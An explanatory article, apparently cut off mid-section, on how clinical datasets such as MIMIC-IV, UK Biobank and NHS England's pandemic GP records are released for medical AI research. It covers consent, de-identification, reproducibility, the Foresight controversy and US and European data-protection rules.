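# Access to Clinical Data for Medical AI: Credentialed Releases such as MIMIC and Restricted Datasets

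## What open, credentialed and restricted clinical datasets are

A clinical dataset is a collection of patient records taken from a hospital's working systems and arranged for research. Developers of medical AI train and test their models on such datasets. Most of the records are the usual notes a hospital keeps when it treats people, and most of those people never joined a study. Anyone can download some of these datasets online, while others never leave the hospital that made them. The conditions of access affect the risk to patients' privacy and who outside the original team can check a published result.

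In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) proposed a rule for deciding which diagnoses from a hospital's own AI system can go through without a doctor's review, and tested it on 1,605 cases. Of these, 1,150 came from MIMIC-IV (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a credentialed database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Any researcher who completes a training course and signs an agreement can download the records and use public scripts to rebuild the same cases. Another 181 cases came from a restricted dataset of liver cancer patients at West China Hospital in Chengdu. To get access, a researcher has to write to the corresponding author, win the approval of the hospital's ethics committee and sign a data use agreement, the contract that sets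 what a recipient may do with the data.

This arrangement affects three groups of people. Data holders act for the hospital, biobank or agency that controls the records. They are responsible for the records and decide what to release and on what terms. Researchers seeking data need to know which records they can get and how much permission each one requires. Evaluators of a medical AI system, who may work for a regulator or a hospital considering buying it, want to know whether it performs as advertised and often have to work without the developer's data.

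### What the records contain

MIMIC-IV is a typical example. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe tables of laboratory values, prescriptions, doses given, transfers between wards, billing codes and nurses' bedside charts from intensive care. Discharge summaries and radiology reports add free text. Related datasets add images (chest X-rays, in MIMIC's case) and signals such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity hundreds of times a second. Each patient can have a lot of data. Qiu and colleagues extracted 873 imaging reports and 28,304 laboratory results for the 181 liver patients in Chengdu, all from the 90 days before a procedure.

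Developers want these records because they pair what doctors knew at a given moment with what happened next. Training a model to predict death requires knowing which patients died, so Johnson and colleagues matched their patients against the Massachusetts death registry to find deaths after discharge. Testing a diagnostic agent requires patients' histories and test results. In Qiu and colleagues' multi-turn tests, one model played the patient and answered from the recorded history, while the model under test asked questions, ordered investigations and received the real patient's results. A grader then compared its diagnosis with the recorded one. Developers probably couldn't build such a test from textbooks. They could use synthetic records instead, but Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) argue in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* that such records often lack rare diseases and unusual combinations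 of treatment, the cases where a model is most likely to go wrong.

Nobody wrote the original records for research, however. Hospital coders list up to 39 diagnoses per stay, in rough order, for billing, and Johnson and colleagues warn researchers not to treat that order as a ranking of medical importance.

### From open to private

Open access means that anyone can download the data without applying. The classic example is the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which contains 48 ECG recordings of about half an hour each, from 47 patients. It is available on PhysioNet, the data-sharing site that MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology manages.

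Under credentialed access, anyone who proves their identity, completes training and signs an agreement can download the data. This process vets the person more than the project. MIMIC-IV works this way, and PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* states that every member of a team or class must qualify individually.

Under restricted access, the data holder decides on each request, usually after an ethics review and a data-protection review, which checks that the use of personal data is lawful and its risks are under control. The Korean dataset K-MIMIC-MORTAL is restricted, so its access rules differ from those of the Boston database MIMIC despite the similar name. According to *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026), researchers need approval through a platform that Seoul National University Hospital operates.

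Fully private data stay with the holder and its chosen partners. Wu and colleagues give the data behind Google's breast cancer detection model as their example, and consider results from such models nearly impossible to verify. They find this most worrying when developers claim that their model outperforms human experts.

The line between restricted and private data is not always clear. *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model* also uses operating-room and intensive care cohorts from the Seoul hospital. Its data statement lists these as not publicly available but allows researchers with approval from the hospital's ethics board to inquire about access. Whether the data are restricted or private depends on how often such requests are granted, which outsiders cannot know. PhysioNet also labels some datasets "Restricted Access", which can be confusing because the main condition is PhysioNet's separate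 data use agreement and no committee reviews each request.

These terms are used most confusingly for MIMIC, which is free of charge but mostly subject to access conditions. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) credits it with an "open access model", and *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV* calls it "an open database". Johnson and colleagues themselves put "freely accessible" in their title. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (2016) is labelled "Credentialed Access", but its abstract begins by describing a "freely-available database". *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) describes the access terms correctly. It calls MIMIC-IV publicly available but specifies that it is credentialed-access data, whose users may not redistribute it, try to identify anyone in it or use it for anything except research. A few parts of the MIMIC family are open, including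 a small demonstration extract of MIMIC-IV and the MIMIC-III waveforms, but the full hospital tables and clinical notes are not.

Qiu and colleagues could not publish the cases they derived from MIMIC-IV because the agreement forbids it, so a reader has to qualify for access separately and rebuild them. Surveys of how much medical AI research uses "public" data, including the one by Wu and colleagues, tend to count MIMIC as public. A high share of public data in such a survey therefore does not mean that just anyone could rerun the work.

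### From mailed tapes to hospital databases

In the 1980s researchers normally kept their databases closed for their own benefit, according to *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*. But a group at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital had begun collecting and digitising ECGs in 1975, both to study irregular heartbeats and to share the recordings. Merchant (2026), in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard*, reports that the team built its own computers, wrote more than 100,000 annotations and copied the tapes one by one. The tapes were ready by the summer of 1980. The team expected fewer than a dozen groups to want them, but mailed about 100 copies over the following decade. US regulators eventually made the recordings part of their requirements for evaluating commercial arrhythmia software. The American Heart Association built a comparable collection in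 the same period, but Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models*, reports that it never became publicly available and never had the same impact. Clifford has led PhysioNet's competitions since 2015 and so is not a neutral judge, but the regulators' use of the MIT recordings supports his assessment.

Roger Mark and George Moody of MIT founded PhysioNet in 1999 with Ary Goldberger of Beth Israel and Eugene Stanley of Boston University, using money from the US National Institutes of Health. The arrhythmia recordings became its first database. MIMIC developed over the same years. The first version held bedside signals from a little over 90 patients, with demographic details that staff had transcribed from paper. MIMIC-III, in 2015, covered more than 40,000 people. MIMIC-IV came out in August 2020 under the same access rules as its predecessor, according to the MIT Laboratory for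 Computational Physiology's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020), and *M3* (2025) puts the current release at 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays. The 1980 recordings stayed open throughout, but whole hospital records did not get the same treatment, presumably because a discharge summary can identify a patient far more easily than half an hour of heartbeats. By June 2025, Clifford counted 215 open databases on PhysioNet and more than 150 credentialed ones, and the credentialed group held much more data.

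### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous records

Access rules protect patients, and so do changes to the records themselves. Authors often use three terms for the changed records as if they were interchangeable. De-identified data have had identifiers removed to a stated standard. Pseudonymised data have codes in place of identifiers, and somebody can still link the codes back to people. Anonymous data can no longer reasonably be linked to a person by anyone, so they fall outside European data-protection law.

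| State | What the file holds | Who could find the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller, born 14 March 1951, hospital number 5507321. Admitted 3 February 2019. Lactate 4.1 at 09:10, 2.3 at 13:10. "Mrs Keller, retired harbour pilot from Gloucester, has sepsis." | Anyone who opens the file |
| Pseudonymised | P-0417, born 1951. Admitted 3 February 2019. Lactate 4.1 at 09:10, 2.3 at 13:10. "P-0417, retired harbour pilot, has sepsis." | Anyone with the hospital's key, which links P-0417 to 5507321; possibly others |
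| De-identified | Patient 18203345, aged 67. Admitted 10 February 2154. Lactate 4.1 at 09:10, 2.3 at 13:10. "Mrs ___, retired harbour pilot from ___, has sepsis." | Possibly someone who knows of a harbour pilot who fell ill |
| Anonymous | Woman in her sixties with sepsis, lactate high and then lower. No code, date or note, and many identical rows. | Nobody, with reasonable effort |

The de-identified row imitates MIMIC-IV. Johnson and colleagues gave each patient a random number and moved all of that patient's dates by the same amount, so the two blood tests are still four hours apart. Software then replaced any identifier it found in the notes with three underscores. They followed the Safe Harbor rule in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The rule lists 18 kinds of identifier but does not name occupation, so "harbour pilot" may well remain. Re-identification, or working out whose record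 it is, remains possible in principle.

The anonymous row is the safest of the four but the least useful, because a model could learn very little about the course of sepsis from it.

A file can be both de-identified, meaning that someone has removed identifying details, and pseudonymised, meaning that a key still links its records to patients. Qiu and colleagues removed names, admission numbers and exact dates from the Chengdu liver records and call them de-identified, but they also mention a list, which they withhold, connecting study numbers to hospital record numbers. By that account the records are pseudonymised, at least from the hospital's side. Calling such data anonymous is a more serious mistake. *Laboratory‐Detected Clostridioides difficile Stool‐Test Positivity and Mortality in Sepsis* makes it with MIMIC-IV, stating that sensitive health information "will remain anonymous". The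 data use agreement prohibits re-identification, and there would be little reason for that if the data were anonymous. The United States and Europe have different legal tests for anonymity, and a dataset can pass one and fail the other.

### Reproducing a result and testing on new patients

A medical AI paper can be checked in several ways, each of which calls for different data. Wu and colleagues, following McDermott and colleagues, distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. Technical reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code. Statistical reproducibility means getting an equivalent result after resampling the data or changing the random seed. Conceptual reproducibility means the claim holds in a new but similar setting, such as with different patients or a different model.

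The Qiu study illustrates all of them. Its researchers rebuilt a published set of abdominal-pain cases from MIMIC-IV using the original scripts, and got 2,389 cases where the publishers had reported 2,400. Different versions of a language-processing library caused the gap. Technical reproductions of a dataset rarely come much closer, and this one was possible only because both teams could obtain the same records. For a statistical check, the Qiu researchers split their cases at random 200 times, set the acceptance threshold on one part and tested on the other. The accepted diagnoses met the 95% accuracy target in 198 splits on one MIMIC-IV set and 192 on the other, although on the second set the system usually needed five attempts per case.

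When the system accepted the half of cases it scored highest, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right on the first MIMIC-IV set, but 55.5% were right on VivaBench, an open set of cases from nine groups of specialties. The figure was 98.9% again on the Chengdu patients. This is weak confirmation, because every accepted case had the same, more common type of liver cancer, and a plain search for cancer terms in the imaging reports matched the system's accuracy across the whole group. Without the imaging reports, the figure fell to 84.6%.

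External validation means testing a system on patients from a place or time that played no part in building it, which is separate from reproducing a published number. Someone with MIMIC credentials and the code could confirm the 98.9% exactly and still learn nothing about how the system would perform in, say, Lagos. Qiu and colleagues accept this and warn that a threshold from one hospital must be recalibrated on local cases before another can use it. Conversely, a hospital in Lagos could test the system on its own patients without seeing any Boston records, provided it can obtain the system.

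Wu and colleagues regard technical reproducibility as the foundation for everything else. They point to research showing that models trained on images from several hospitals learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and argue that outsiders can hardly investigate such failures without code and data. They also accept that a model may be useful for only one population, so failure to generalise is not always a defect. Their case is strong for finding out why a model fails or whether a result was reported honestly, but weaker for an evaluator who only needs to know whether a product is safe for their own patients, since a good external test answers that directly.

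Such a test can also use data that outsiders never see. In PhysioNet's annual competitions, the organisers run each team's program on a sequestered test set, which the developers never receive. According to Clifford, the organisers also retrain each submitted model from the team's own code to check whether the results can be reproduced.

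## Deciding whose permission is needed: consent, waiver or opt-out

Researchers can use patient records if patients consent, if an ethics board waives the need for consent, or if the law allows the use unless a patient objects. Three similar AI models each used a different one of these routes. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on forecasting the course of intensive care, describes a family of models that treat a patient's history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one. One of them, ETHOS, was trained on MIMIC-IV, whose patients were not asked for consent. Delphi-2M was trained on the records of 0.4 million volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research collection. A national version of Foresight was trained on the records of about 57 million people in England, which researchers could use only for work on the COVID-19 pandemic. NHS England, which runs the country's health service, paused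 that project in June 2025 after doctors objected.

Consent can cover one study or research in general, so there are four grounds in all.

| Ground | Who decides | What patients hear | Whether they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Each patient, for one study | The study's aims and risks, before it starts | Yes |
| Broad consent | Each patient once, then a committee for each project | The general kind of research, but not the projects | Yes, from future use |
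| Waiver of consent | An ethics board | Often nothing | Rarely, because few know they are included |
| Use by default with an opt-out | The law or the data holder, then any patient who objects | Public notices, which many never see | They can refuse future sharing, with exceptions |

### Consent to one study or to research in general

Specific consent works best when researchers know what they want to find out before they meet the patient. *Symptom clusters in Long COVID in the UK* (2026) used machine learning to group participants in the national Covid-19 Infection Survey by their symptoms. Every participant aged 16 or over had given written consent to the survey. Parents or carers consented for younger children, and those aged 10 to 15 also gave written assent. Long Covid is an obvious topic for a Covid survey, so the new study stayed close to what participants had agreed to.

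Consent is harder to obtain for hospital records. A patient who arrives with sepsis in 2012 cannot consent to a model that a university will train in 2026, because nobody has thought of it yet. Studies that recruit volunteers usually address this with broad consent. People who join the British study Our Future Health agree, under its *Participant privacy notice*, that it can access, store and link health records held by other organisations, and that it will keep collecting them for many years. Links to non-health data need a further consent.

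UK Biobank has worked on similar terms since the 2000s. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), participants agreed to share identified information about themselves and to let the charity de-identify it for research. Researchers then apply with a project, and the charity decides on each application without asking participants again, so a participant who would dislike a particular use has to rely on the charity to turn it down.

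### Waiver by an ethics board

The main American regulation on research with human subjects, the Common Rule, lets an ethics board waive consent altogether. Under the 2018 revision, the board must find that:

- the research carries no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable records, researchers could not practicably do it without the identifying details;
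- the waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare;
- researchers will give patients relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

Most of the argument is about what counts as practicable. Writing to a few hundred recent patients clearly qualifies, but writing to everyone in a database that covers fourteen years of admissions to a Boston hospital may not, since many of them have moved and many have died.

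The rule also gives hospitals a reason not to ask for broad consent, beyond the expense of contacting patients. If a patient is asked and refuses, no board can later waive consent for research on that patient's identifiable records, whereas a hospital that never asks can still seek a waiver for everybody.

Research on de-identified records often needs neither consent nor a waiver. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom a researcher deals with directly or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Someone who downloads properly de-identified records does neither, so in most cases the research legally involves no human subjects. The definition also excludes people who have died.

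MIMIC depends on both parts of the rule. Building MIMIC-III meant handling the original records to de-identify them, so the ethics boards of the hospital and MIT had to consider consent. They waived it because the project did not affect care and the released records would be de-identified. The hospital's board granted a waiver for MIMIC-IV as well. Users then rely on the de-identification. *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026), which used MIMIC-IV and a second database covering 208 American hospitals to train models that predict deaths in hospital, gives the standard justification that the work needed no further ethical approval because the data were de-identified and the analysis was retrospective. One decision in Boston thus covers thousands of later projects, including kinds that the board could not have foreseen.

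UK Biobank's volunteers have much more say than MIMIC's patients. They know they are in the collection, and a committee reviews each project. After researchers' copies of the data were found for sale in April 2026, UK Biobank wrote to every participant so they could decide whether to stay, and few have asked to leave. Telling MIMIC's patients about a similar leak would be much harder, since most of them have never heard of the database. However, a student with a MIMIC credential can start work without persuading anyone that the project is worthwhile.

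### Use by default, with an opt-out

Under an opt-out, records are available for research unless the patient objects. England uses this approach for much of its NHS data, and the European Health Data Space, the EU's new scheme for reusing health records, gives patients a right to opt out.

In England, general practitioners (GPs) hold the most complete lifelong records. Each GP practice is the data controller for its patients, which means it is legally responsible for their records, and its partners decide what to share (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). But ministers can direct NHS England to collect records for a stated purpose, as they did during the pandemic.

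Patients in England have two ways to opt out. An opt-out at their GP practice stops their GP record from leaving the practice for research and planning. The national data opt-out covers confidential information that NHS bodies would otherwise share for those purposes. According to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by medConfidential, which campaigns for medical confidentiality, the pandemic collection took the coded GP history of every patient who had not opted out at their practice. The national opt-out did not apply because of an exception for pandemic work, which medConfidential accepts as legitimate. For Foresight, the news site DESIblitz reported that the national opt-out did not apply because the data were de-identified.

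Either way, someone could register the national opt-out, believe their records would not be used, and still be among the 57 million people in Foresight's data. The researchers could not have corrected this, because NHS England decides whether the opt-out applies and researchers cannot see who has registered one. An opt-out protects patients only from the uses it covers, and few patients will ever read the list of those uses.

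### What a withdrawal can reach

Withdrawal mostly affects future releases, because a data holder can leave a patient out of the next release but has less control over copies already handed out. UK Biobank let approved researchers download de-identified data from 2012, and it moved nearly all of them to its own online platform only in mid-2024. Its contract requires researchers to delete their copies when a project ends. In June 2026 the Oversight Committee recommended that UK Biobank get confirmation of these deletions and audit them, which suggests that UK Biobank could not previously be sure the copies had been deleted. A volunteer who withdraws today can expect to be removed from the platform, but cannot know whether a university server still holds an old copy of their data.

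A patient who wanted their records removed from MIMIC would first have to learn that the database exists, guess that they are in it, and find someone able to link them to the random number that identifies their records. Even then, the hospital could remove them only from future versions.

Removing a patient's data from a trained model is harder still. Each patient's data slightly changes a very large number of parameters, so there is no single record to delete. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without that patient's data, which a developer seems unlikely to do for one person. Whether the whole model can be deleted instead depends on where it is kept. NHS England could delete Foresight if it had to, because the model has never left its secure platform, but nobody can delete every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

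### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In the two best-known British disputes, the hospital or agency held the records lawfully, and the disagreement was about what it then did with them.

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind personal data on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to warn doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The hospital relied on implied consent, the usual assumption that patients accept their data being shared among the people who treat them. Streams used a standard NHS formula and no machine learning, but this did not affect the legal question.

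The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, rejected this in July 2017. In its announcement, reposted in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), the ICO described the transfer as part of a trial to test the system and found that the hospital had not adequately informed patients. Testing software is not treatment, and a patient who came in with a broken wrist would expect the radiologist to see the record but would hardly expect a technology company to receive it to test a kidney alert.

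The ICO ruled against the hospital, which as data controller was responsible for the transfer. The trust signed an undertaking to put the project on a proper legal footing and commission an audit, but it was not fined. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, doubted that the failure could have met the legal test for a fine, which required a likelihood of substantial damage or distress. The ruling settled the principle that implied consent does not extend beyond care, but the penalty alone would have done little to deter other data holders.

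### Foresight and the pandemic records

The researchers at University College London and King's College London who built Foresight wanted to model the whole population. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and medications, from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. The project got access to the data through a data science centre at Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), one of the research centres involved, announced the work on 7 May.

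Less than a month later, the project was paused. A joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it that GP data collected for Covid-19 research were being used to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO and to stop processing the data in the meantime, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England agreed to the pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project, as Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported.

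NHS England defended the project, telling Digital Health News that a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers covered the work, that the GP profession's advisory group had reviewed the agreement, and that staff checked any results before releasing them from the secure platform.

medConfidential disputes that this amounted to approval. Citing official minutes, it says that the GP advisory group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, whereas Foresight began in 2023, and that it could find no mention of the model in the minutes at all. Both accounts can be true. The doctors' group reviewed a programme on Covid and heart disease, and the programme later took in a generative model that the doctors had not heard of. medConfidential also reports that NHS England ended the arrangement in June 2025 under which HDR UK's own board had approved such projects, and sent the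 pending ones to its independent data advisory group, which at first declined to support most of them. If that is right, NHS England itself no longer thought the old process good enough.

The harder question is whether Foresight was Covid research. NHS England's case study gives the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic and lists uses beyond Covid as something for the future. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides by a Foresight researcher, also notes that the data were available only for Covid-related research. But the May publicity described predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses, and medConfidential complains that it barely mentioned the Covid limit. An ordinary statistical analysis is designed to answer a particular question. A model that can predict any of 40,000 kinds of event is not limited in this way, so a limit on purpose has to cover what people do with the model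 after training as well as the reason they gave for building it.

NHS England also maintained, according to DESIblitz, that the training data were anonymised and that European-style data-protection law did not apply. This argument is weak because, by medConfidential's account, NHS England replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code and left the other fields unchanged. That makes the records pseudonymised, and the ICO's guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data.

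HDR UK researchers posted a preprint on the project in August 2026. According to the preprint, as quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, by the time of the pause the team had trained several versions of the model, made predictions about direct and indirect Covid outcomes, and begun to evaluate them, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure platform. medConfidential concludes that the enthusiastic claims of 2025 had no checked evidence behind them. The criticism is fair in that outsiders could not have tested those claims, but the researchers could look at results inside the platform and may have seen some evidence there.

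The same article is the only public account of how the ICO dealt with medConfidential's complaint. According to it, HDR UK told the ICO that it had made no decisions about access, and the ICO accepted that NHS England was the data controller. medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts this, because it gives an HDR UK address for people who want the data and credits an HDR UK scientist with coordinating approvals. An address for first enquiries is weak evidence of who made the decisions, and the missing record of independent review is a much stronger point.

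NHS England's page on Foresight, last edited in July 2025, lists the project as paused. After the preprint came out in August 2026, medConfidential wrote that the project was still paused. It also says HDR UK has applied to move the work to a Welsh secure platform.

The government has widened the permitted use of the pandemic GP records. According to NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, ministers issued directions in February that require NHS England to share the records for health research unrelated to Covid, on certain conditions, mainly that patients consent. Many volunteers in long-running studies had already agreed to share their GP records, but practices had to check each person's consent by hand, and the data did not always arrive, according to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service*. Doctors' representatives objected that a new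 purpose could damage fragile trust, as Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) reported. The health department replied that it would share data only for patients who had given explicit consent. medConfidential says the directions tore up the original promise. They did break the promise that the records would serve Covid work only, but a patient who signed a form asking for their record to go to a study has little to complain about. The directions do not help Foresight, because the 57 million people in its data signed no such form.

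### Whether to ask everyone

The simplest argument for asking patients' permission is that their records are part of their private lives, and they confided the information to get treated. A practical argument is that patients who expect their words to end up in an AI model may tell their doctor less, which makes the record worse for both treatment and research. Hawthorne similarly warned that advances in AI would suffer if patients lost trust. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that researchers use only the data of people who want it used.

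The main scientific objection to requiring consent is that patients who consent differ from those who do not. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison, Silver and colleagues, 2004) describes what happened when Canadian hospitals had to get consent before adding stroke patients to a registry. Only about half of the eligible patients enrolled in the registry's second phase, even with nurses assigned to the task. Of those who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. A model trained only on the enrolled patients would have greatly underestimated how deadly stroke is. The registry spent roughly half a million Canadian dollars on consent in its first two years.

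Few of the missing patients had refused. Mostly the nurses could not reach them in time, because they had died or gone home, or were too ill to talk. So the bias came largely from having to ask for consent, and an opt-out would have avoided most of it, since patients who say nothing are included.

Volunteer studies have a milder form of the same problem. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants With Those of the General Population* (Fry et al., 2017) found that about 5.5% of the people invited to join UK Biobank took part, and that participants were healthier and lived in less deprived areas than the general population. Researchers can still use such a group to study how smoking relates to cancer, but they should be much more careful about using it to predict how many people in Liverpool will fall ill. NHS England argues in support of Foresight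 that whole-population records include minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets tend to miss.

Selection bias is a good reason not to require individual consent for old hospital records, but it doesn't justify using them without telling patients and doctors. The ICO faulted the Royal Free for failing to inform patients, and the BMA complained that doctors had not known about Foresight and could not tell whether anyone had followed the correct process. A notice and a proper review would have addressed much of both complaints with little harm to the research.

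How much the public objects seems to depend on who handles the data. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that roughly 60,000 more people in England opted out over four months. The minister, James Frith, blamed mistrust of Palantir, the American software company that supplies the NHS's new data platform. That is about one person in a thousand, too few to bias most research if the objectors are spread evenly, but they may not be. The number of opt-outs is also a poor measure of public opinion, because people who have never heard of the opt-out cannot use it.

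## Passing data-protection review in the United States and Europe

Before a hospital releases patient records, its privacy staff must check that the release is lawful. In the United States, the main health privacy law stops applying once the records are properly de-identified. In Europe, data-protection law applies as long as someone could reasonably trace a record back to a patient, so the same file can pass review in the United States and be held up in Europe.

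A hypothetical hospital wants to share the records of 40,000 intensive care patients. Its staff have deleted names and addresses, replaced each hospital number with a random code, shifted each patient's dates by a random amount and cleaned the doctors' notes. The IT department keeps a list linking the codes to the hospital numbers, in case someone finds an error. A nearby university wants to train a sepsis model on the file, and teams in Toronto and Chengdu will later want to check the result. This section considers the case first with the hospital in Cleveland, then in Munich.

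### Cleveland: what HIPAA covers

HIPAA's Privacy Rule binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, nearly all hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle records for them. It protects information about a person's health, care or payments that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to. Coverage therefore depends on who holds the record as well as what it contains, so the rule protects a heart rate in a hospital chart but usually not the same reading on a smartwatch company's server.

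A hospital can give researchers protected records if patients authorise it in writing, or if an ethics or privacy board waives that authorisation. It needs neither for de-identified records. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two accepted methods, which are removing a fixed list of identifiers or having an expert judge the risk of re-identification very small. A file that meets either standard is no longer protected health information, so the HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer limits who may have it.

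Data can still count as de-identified if the hospital's IT department keeps a list matching codes to patients. The Privacy Rule lets a hospital keep a code for re-identifying its own patients, provided it does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. The code can be a random number, for example, but not a scrambled Social Security number.

Under HIPAA, the de-identified Cleveland file can go to the university without a contract. It can also go to Toronto, because nothing in the Privacy Rule depends on the recipient's country. This makes research easier but leaves patients less protected, since HIPAA does not forbid a recipient outside the health system from trying to identify them. MIMIC's data use agreement does forbid re-identification. A hospital may ask for such an agreement when it shares de-identified data, but HIPAA does not require one.

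### Keeping the real dates

Shifted dates make the file less useful. If every admission is dated in the 2150s, someone checking the sepsis model cannot find out whether it still worked after the hospital changed its antibiotic policy or during the first Covid wave.

HIPAA has an intermediate category between identifiable and de-identified data, called the limited data set. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, phone numbers and record numbers, but can keep real dates, ages, towns and postcodes. It may share the result only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement. The agreement states who may use the data and for what, and requires the recipient to protect it, report any misuse, and not identify or contact the patients. The hospital then needs neither the patients' authorisation nor a waiver of it.

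A limited data set is still protected health information, so the hospital remains responsible for it. If the university violates the agreement and the hospital cannot correct the violation, the hospital must stop sharing the data and report the violation to HHS. A team in Toronto can sign the same agreement, although the hospital would find it harder to enforce there.

A file with real dates and postcodes is often better for checking a published model, and getting it takes one contract. But the hospital has to manage an agreement with every recipient, and the dates and postcodes make the file a poor candidate for release to thousands of people.

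### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

Since 2025, U.S. reviewers have also had to consider a Justice Department rule intended to keep large collections of Americans' data away from certain foreign governments. The rule was published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, guidance from the CU Anschutz medical campus in Colorado, gives the start date as 8 April 2025 and lists six "countries of concern": China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also applies to "covered persons" tied to those countries, such as companies they own and people who mainly live there.

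This rule still covers de-identified files. The DOJ's definition of bulk data applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified" or encrypted. The law blog Healthcare Law Insights (2026) warns that a hospital can comply fully with HIPAA and still break the rule. HIPAA protects individual patients from exposure, whereas the Justice Department worries about what a foreign government could do with a whole population's records, especially if it can match them against other data it has collected.

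L&E Global's *The DOJ Bulk Data Transfer Rule* sets out how many people a collection must cover to count as bulk:

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |

The count includes all transfers between the same two parties over the previous 12 months, so the hospital could not avoid the threshold by sending the file in five instalments of 8,000. A test set of 181 people, the size of Qiu and colleagues' liver cohort, would fall far below the threshold if it held only ordinary clinical records.

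The rule prohibits data brokerage, meaning the sale or licensing of data or a similar commercial transaction, with a covered person. It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements with covered persons if the American side meets federal security requirements. Paying a company in Shenzhen to label doctors' notes would be a vendor agreement.

It is less clear whether the definition covers giving the file to a researcher in Chengdu free of charge. A free transfer for research does not look much like a commercial transaction, but it usually comes with a licence, and the definition mentions licensing. Many hospital lawyers would probably refuse the request because of this uncertainty.

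Two exceptions matter for research. The rule exempts work under a federal grant, leaving oversight to the funding agency. It also excludes data that anyone can already get from an unrestricted open-access repository, such as the MIT-BIH heart recordings. A credentialed release probably does not qualify for this second exception, because users have to apply.

The Toronto team is not a covered person, so the hospital can make an agreement with it. If the agreement counts as brokerage, the hospital must get the team's written promise not to resell or license the data to a covered person.

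### The NIH ban

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, went further for the data it controls. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 2 April, barred institutions in the same six countries from the agency's controlled-access repositories, which hold data researchers must apply to use. The ban took effect on 4 April. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, the repositories include a cancer statistics database that scientists in China used heavily, and NIH also ended ongoing projects.

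This ban depends on where the institution is. It applies regardless of payment, the number of patients, or whether the records are de-identified, as most in these repositories already are. In September 2025 NIH tied its security standards for the repositories to the Justice Department's rule, and in December it restated the ban in a proposed policy on controlled-access data.

The ban covers the Cleveland file only if the hospital deposits it in one of these repositories. In that case, researchers in Toronto could still apply for access, but those in Chengdu could not. Qiu and colleagues have used MIMIC-IV alongside data from Chengdu patients in work with Chinese hospitals, but they may have downloaded MIMIC-IV before the rules changed.

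The ban makes results harder to check, because Chinese groups can no longer rerun models trained on NIH data to confirm or challenge the findings. It is hard to judge from outside how much security this adds. The ban makes casual bulk downloading harder, but a government determined to get the records could look for someone in a permitted country to download them.

### Munich: are the records personal data?

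European reviewers first determine whether the file contains personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The Munich hospital can use the list in its IT department to link every code back to a patient, so for the hospital the records are pseudonymised and remain personal data. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether they were also personal data for a university that receives the coded records without the list.

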